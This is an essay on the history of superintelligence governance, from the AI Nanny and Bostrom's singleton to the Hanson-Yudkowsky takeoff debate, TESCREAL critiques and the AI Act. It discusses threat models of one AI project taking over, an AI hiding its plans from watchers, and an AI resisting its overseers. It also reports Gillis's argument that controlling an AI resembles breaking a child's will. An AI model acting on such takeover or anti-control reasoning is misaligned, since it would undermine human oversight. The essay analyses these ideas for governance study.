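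Critics doubted that a Nanny AI would be easier to build than a Friendly AI. According to LessWrong's entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. When Althaus (2011) shared the article on LessWrong in *LINK*, Vladimir Nesov replied that a Nanny seemed even harder, because its builders would face the usual problems and also have to make it carry out one specific wish.

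The rule about majorities suggests that the critics were right. To follow it, the Nanny must predict what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of, which is a small version of coherent extrapolated volition. The rule also gives little protection to a minority of 10%. The handover is difficult too, because somebody must develop the Nanny's successor while the Nanny suppresses technologies that threaten its control. The Nanny would need a test for Friendliness to tell a promising successor from a dangerous rival.

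The time limit is an improvement on the Sysop. If the Nanny's goals had a 0.1% chance of going wrong each year, the chance of failure would be about 18% over 200 years and almost 100% over 10,000 years. But the limit helps only if the Nanny still obeys it when the time comes. Goertzel's 2012 journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

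Goertzel told people who feared a secret override that others would suspect the developers of having one, and might capture and torture them to get the password. This is a weak deterrent, because developers who really controlled the Nanny would have its robots to protect them. His other suggestion, an open and democratic project, is better. He answered "Oops" to an imagined question about what would happen if people found a fatal flaw just after switching the Nanny on.

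Goertzel later moved towards decentralisation. Big Think's page *Ben Goertzel* describes his company SingularityNET as a project to create benevolent, decentralised AI, and his interview on The Trajectory is titled "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good". Yudkowsky suggested in *AGI Ruin* that the builders of a limited AI might have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, for instance by destroying the world's AI chips. This resembles Goertzel's AI Nanny, but Yudkowsky had been writing about AIs that prevent rivals since 2000, so he had no need to borrow the idea.

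### One power or many in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom brought the singleton, his term for a world with one highest decision-making agency, to a much larger readership. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether the arrival of superintelligence would leave one power in charge or many. He thought this depended largely on how fast the AI improved, for which he gave a simple formula:

Rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement.

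If researchers put in 100 units of effort a year and each point of improvement takes 10 units, an AI gains 10 points a year. If the AI can then add 900 units a year itself, it gains 100 points a year. But if each point has also become ten times harder, it still gains only 10. Bostrom expected that a rise over hours or days would give one project a decisive lead, while a rise over decades would let rivals keep up.

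In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom also considered a world in which no single power dominates. He drew on Robin Hanson's 1994 article in *Extropy*, which argued that cheap copies of uploaded human minds would compete for work and push wages down to the cost of running a copy. Bostrom compared human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 but only about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars had made most of them unprofitable to feed.

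Bostrom also thought many powers might later combine into one. *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), by the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, describes how he imagined a "global superintelligent Leviathan" that would enforce treaties. Its creators could design it to serve every party that had a say in its construction. People without a say would have to rely on the generosity of those who had one.

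Bostrom compared coherent extrapolated volition, from Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, with other ways to choose the AI's goals. One alternative was for the AI to do whatever is morally right, but this might require enormous sacrifices from humans. Another was for it to rule out everything morally wrong and then choose whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured. This second alternative protects outsiders such as animals better than Yudkowsky's proposal does, if the AI can work out what morality requires.

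The book has the strongest kind of connection with the extropian debates, because Bostrom had taken part in them and cited them. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, its future chief executive Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject, and soon afterwards he asked governments to regulate superhuman AI. Bell and Taillandier connect Bostrom's work with more than $300 million that philanthropists have invested in AI safety since 2015. The Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers have advised governments and companies, started in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

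This is good evidence that the book changed what people worried about, but weaker evidence that it changed which policies they chose, since Altman went on to run one of the companies competing to build the technology.

### The vulnerable world

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that if people keep drawing, they will probably get a black ball, and it will ruin them unless they have first left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can make states cooperate, and at least a few people want to cause destruction.

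One of his examples was a nuclear bomb that anybody could make from household materials. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a bomb to destroy a city. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800 people, and if police stopped 99% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed.

Bostrom concluded that such a world would need preventive policing of almost everyone, and illustrated this with a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck that sends video and sound to monitoring stations. Other black balls tempt states rather than individuals, and would require strong global governance. He knew that the same powers could support permanent tyranny, and did not claim the hypothesis was true. His position had changed little since January 1997, when he told the extropians that a stronger United Nations might have to supervise the most dangerous technologies.

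Bostrom's remedy, universal surveillance, is more drastic than many dangers require. An attacker making a virus may need to order DNA, and many suppliers have screened their orders since 2009. If screening stopped 95% of the 800 attackers and police caught 99% of the remaining 40, fewer than one attack would succeed on average, and nobody would have to wear a camera. This works only for weapons that need something suppliers can withhold. If a black ball requires only a home computer and a program that anyone can download, Bostrom's choice between surveillance and disaster is harder to avoid.

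### Could one project outrun the world?

The case for a single authority is strongest if the first project to build superintelligence will end up with all the power anyway. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether that would happen on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that would use its tools to make better tools, keep them secret, and eventually expand suddenly to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson concluded that good tools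 need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He then listed factors that affect how far the winner of a race gets ahead. The lead grows if a few crucial choices decide quality, or if past wins make future wins easier. It shrinks if competitors need one another's products, share standards or learn one another's secrets. He thought farming and industry had spread power more evenly than earlier innovations because information leaked much more easily by then.

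Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors mattered but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools helped people work without changing their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to think. Yudkowsky preferred to compare this to the arrival of human brains, which gave one species control of the planet. He also pointed out that a mind could be far more powerful than everyone else and still be Friendly, so a victory by one project need not be a disaster.

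The disagreement comes down to how fast a project grows compared with the rest of the world:

Time to overtake = log₂(world's capacity ÷ project's capacity) ÷ (project's growth − world's growth),

where growth is the number of doublings in each unit of time. A project that starts with a thousandth of the world's research capacity needs to double about ten times more than everyone else does.

| Project doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Time until the project overtakes it |
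|---|---|---|
| Year | 15 years | 11 years |
| Week | 15 years | 10 weeks |
| Year | 1.1 years | 110 years |
| Week | 1.1 weeks | 2 years |

In the last two rows, the rest of the world copies most of what the project discovers. Leaks make a big difference, so Hanson was right to emphasise them. But even with them, a project that doubles every week overtakes the rest of the world in two years, which leaves little time for new laws.

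So far the leading AI companies have stayed fairly close together, partly because methods and staff move between them. This fits Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose argument is about AIs that do most of the work of improving themselves. Governments can regulate AI as an industry, with liability and competition law, if leads stay small, but if one project can pull far ahead, the rules for that project matter more than all the other rules.

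### Shields in many hands

Several participants in the old debates continued to argue for decentralisation. Drexler joined Bostrom's institute and argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI might consist of many specialised services, with no single agent in control. In *Gaming the Future* (Foresight Institute, 2022), Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson argue that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because voluntary trade and institutions combine the knowledge of billions of people. They say AIs should join it as new participants under the same rules.

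The book keeps Drexler's active shields but proposes making them "multipolar", with mutually suspicious parties watching for dangerous devices and checking one another. This addresses the problem of who controls the shield better than nanarchy did, since no party can easily turn it on the others. But the shield would be slower if several parties had to agree before it acted.

The book emphasises computer security, as Miller had done since 1988, because an AI that can break into any machine has no need to trade with the machine's owner. One hopeful example is seL4, a small operating-system core that uses capability security and has a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. In an American defence project, hackers who started with control of one part of a helicopter's computer could not break out of it to reach the flight controls. The proof does not cover the hardware that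 seL4 runs on.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in a November 2023 essay. He wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims. Mark Grant had assumed in 1997 that widespread technology would help defenders more than attackers, but Buterin treats this as something people have to bring about by choosing what to build.

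Buterin knew some extropian work. He published an introduction to Hanson's futarchy in 2014, and Ethereum named units of its currency after Wei Dai, Nick Szabo and Hal Finney. This shows that extropian work influenced his thinking on markets and digital money. His preference for defensive technology resembles a principle in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, but many people could arrive at that principle independently.

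Buterin recognised that better defences may not be enough against a superintelligence. He wrote that somebody would eventually build one unless a world government could stop every small group with a few chips, so people would have to merge more closely with their machines. Max More had said much the same to Bill Joy in 2000.

### An anarchist's tripwires

William Gillis shares Bostrom's fear of runaway intelligence but rejects his remedy. In a review of *Superintelligence*, Gillis (2018) compares controlling an AI to adults breaking a child's will so that the child stays obedient after growing too strong to hit. He thinks researchers treat the ethics of enslaving a more intelligent mind as an afterthought. His objection has force if the AI is conscious and has interests of its own, but much less if it is an unconscious program that makes paperclips, which Gillis allows is possible.

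Gillis also doubts that a superintelligence could predict people well enough to rule them. He argues that even a "superintelligent Stalin" could not satisfy the desires of billions of complicated minds. More made a similar argument against central planning in 1991. Both arguments have the same gap, because a conqueror doesn't have to satisfy people's desires.

Gillis proposes a set of "tripwires". People would have strong incentives to share discoveries, and would severely punish secrecy and anything that looked like a path to unrivalled power. An AI would then have to hide its plans from a crowd of watchers, and Gillis expects that the rest of the world would use nuclear weapons against it if those plans leaked. He compares people facing such an AI to wasps, which can make humans run away despite being much weaker.

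The tripwires might well stop an AI that needs months to prepare. But they depend on somebody having nuclear weapons, and Gillis also wants a world without governments or anything like them. He doesn't explain who would keep the weapons or decide when to use them. Openness may also help a second reckless project copy the first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a version run by states. They expect governments to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI, starting with cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The resemblance to Gillis is not evidence of influence.

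### New proposals from old participants

Recent governance proposals with a documented link to the old debates do not divide neatly into centralising and decentralising ones. In January 2025, Buterin suggested building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, in case people needed time to prepare for a dangerous AI. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a new permission every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could stop a rival's machines and leave an ally's running.

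This design guards against favouritism, a serious weakness of Bostrom's 1997 plan to let only responsible parties use dangerous technologies. But although it came from a supporter of decentralisation, it would let any one of the three bodies shut down the whole industry worldwide by not signing. If each had a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, through a dispute or an accident, the chips would stop about once every eight months. The chips would also keep running in an emergency if all three bodies went on signing.

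Bostrom moved in the other direction in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which considers leaving development to companies supervised by the host government, with shares that anyone in the world could buy. He argues that this would be more realistic than an international laboratory and would give foreigners a stake in the result. The plan has the same weakness as Hanson's 1994 advice to diversify before uploads arrived, because people with no savings cannot buy shares. Small shareholders would also have almost no control over the company.

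In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy's warning that new technologies would empower extreme individuals. Amodei fears that AI might give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist. His proposed remedies include filters on what AI systems will explain and laws that require companies to disclose risks. He agrees with Joy about the danger but does not call for relinquishment. The treaty that Yudkowsky's institute has been developing since 2023 comes much closer to relinquishment.

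### What the histories claim

The novelist and journalist Jon Evans makes the boldest claim for the extropians' importance. His *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (2022) traces effective altruism, the movement to reduce AI risk, several cults and Bitcoin back to Yudkowsky, a teenage genius who joined the extropians' mailing list. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction brought many readers to his later work. In a comment on a Roots of Progress newsletter, Max More similarly writes that the list discussed many ideas people now consider prophetic, and that Hal Finney and several other extropians created Bitcoin.

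Evans is right that the list connects a surprising number of careers. Shane Legg, for example, had worked for Goertzel before he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis in 2010, and the two met an early investor through a conference held by Yudkowsky's institute. But the list did not necessarily cause everything its members did later. Effective altruism also grew out of Peter Singer's philosophy and charities founded by people with no extropian past. Only one of the Bitcoin paper's eight references is to Dai's b-money. Nobody has shown who Nakamoto was, so More's claim about Finney remains a guess.

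AI safety researchers describe this history differently. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) begins with Alan Turing and with I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. It then covers Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity and Yudkowsky, who founded his institute in 2000. It presents the period before 2000 as speculation and the years afterwards as increasingly formal work.

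Their account correctly credits Good with first having an idea that Evans's readers might attribute to the list. But it starts with Yudkowsky's institute, so it omits the source of his questions, the quarrels over private law, nanotechnology and the state. A reader would learn why a paperclip-making AI might resist its overseers, but might not realize that people first discussed superintelligence as a problem of political power.

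Apolline Taillandier pays more attention to these disagreements. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she finds three ideas of the posthuman future in mostly American sources since the 1960s, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She argues that they involve distinct liberal views of who or what makes history. In their joint article, Bell and Taillandier describe the contrast between More's rejection of the state and Bostrom's wish for states and companies to coordinate as a split within liberalism, and note that earlier transhumanists in Britain had been socialists. Their portrait of More relies mainly on his articles from the early 1990s, and fits those better than the 1998 "Open Society" principles.

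Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres see much less of a split. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces their argument that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also object to building a system with "undefined" applications, because they think engineers can test a machine for safety only if they know what it is for.

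Some evidence supports a shared history between eugenics and transhumanism. Bell and Taillandier show that transhumanists between the wars supported eugenics as well as genetic engineering, and that Julian Huxley later popularised the word "transhumanism". In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s. But the email does not explain why people want to build or regulate AI, and a shared history does not show that they inherited eugenicist values. The extropians wanted parents and patients to choose enhancements for themselves, whereas many eugenicists had wanted the state to decide who could have children.

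The TESCREAL label is also a poor guide to policy. It covers both Yudkowsky, who would bomb a data centre to stop superintelligence, and More, who thinks delay kills people. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the TESCREAL argument to a conspiracy theory and wanted the left to develop its own futurism. They discussed this again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes has a stake in the dispute because the label also covers him.

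Gebru and Torres are more convincing when they say that people who disagree about superintelligence may still share assumptions, such as that it is possible and will decide humanity's future. Those assumptions can draw money and attention away from the harm existing systems do. Gleiberman, who studies effective altruism, goes further and argues that the movement deliberately turned transhumanist optimism into a concern with safety so that it could shape policy. But Bostrom was warning the extropians about catastrophic technologies in 1997, more than a decade before effective altruism had a name, which counts against part of Gleiberman's argument.

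### What came from arms control and product law

Much of AI governance has origins that these histories barely mention. In 1946, more than forty years before *Extropy* appeared, the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union refused. The proposal already contained the main elements of a treaty on superintelligence, and its failure showed the problem such a treaty would face if a great power wouldn't sign.

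The makers of several recent measures have said openly what they used as a model:

| Measure | Acknowledged model | Similar idea in the earlier debates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of an international inspectorate | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Hibbard's inspectorate |
| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (2023) | Biosafety levels for laboratories | Drexler's sealed laboratories |
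| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (2025) | Nuclear deterrence | Gillis's tripwires |
| The European Union's AI Act (2024) | European product-safety law | The Foresight guidelines |

The similarities in the right-hand column often arise because both the earlier proposals and today's copied arms control. Hibbard also modeled his proposal on the nuclear agency, and Joy modeled his on the treaty on biological weapons.

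The AI Act draws even less on extropian ideas. It regulates AI systems much like lifts or medical devices. The maker of a high-risk system has to document it, test it and show that it meets the rules before selling it in Europe. This approach is based on what a product does to the people who use it, so lawmakers needed no theory of superintelligence to write the first draft in 2021.

But that draft said little about general-purpose AI, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups that pressed lawmakers to include it. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, co-founded the institute after Yudkowsky's writings persuaded him that AI was dangerous. The final Act places special duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and its accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, tells them to assess the risk that humans lose control of those models.
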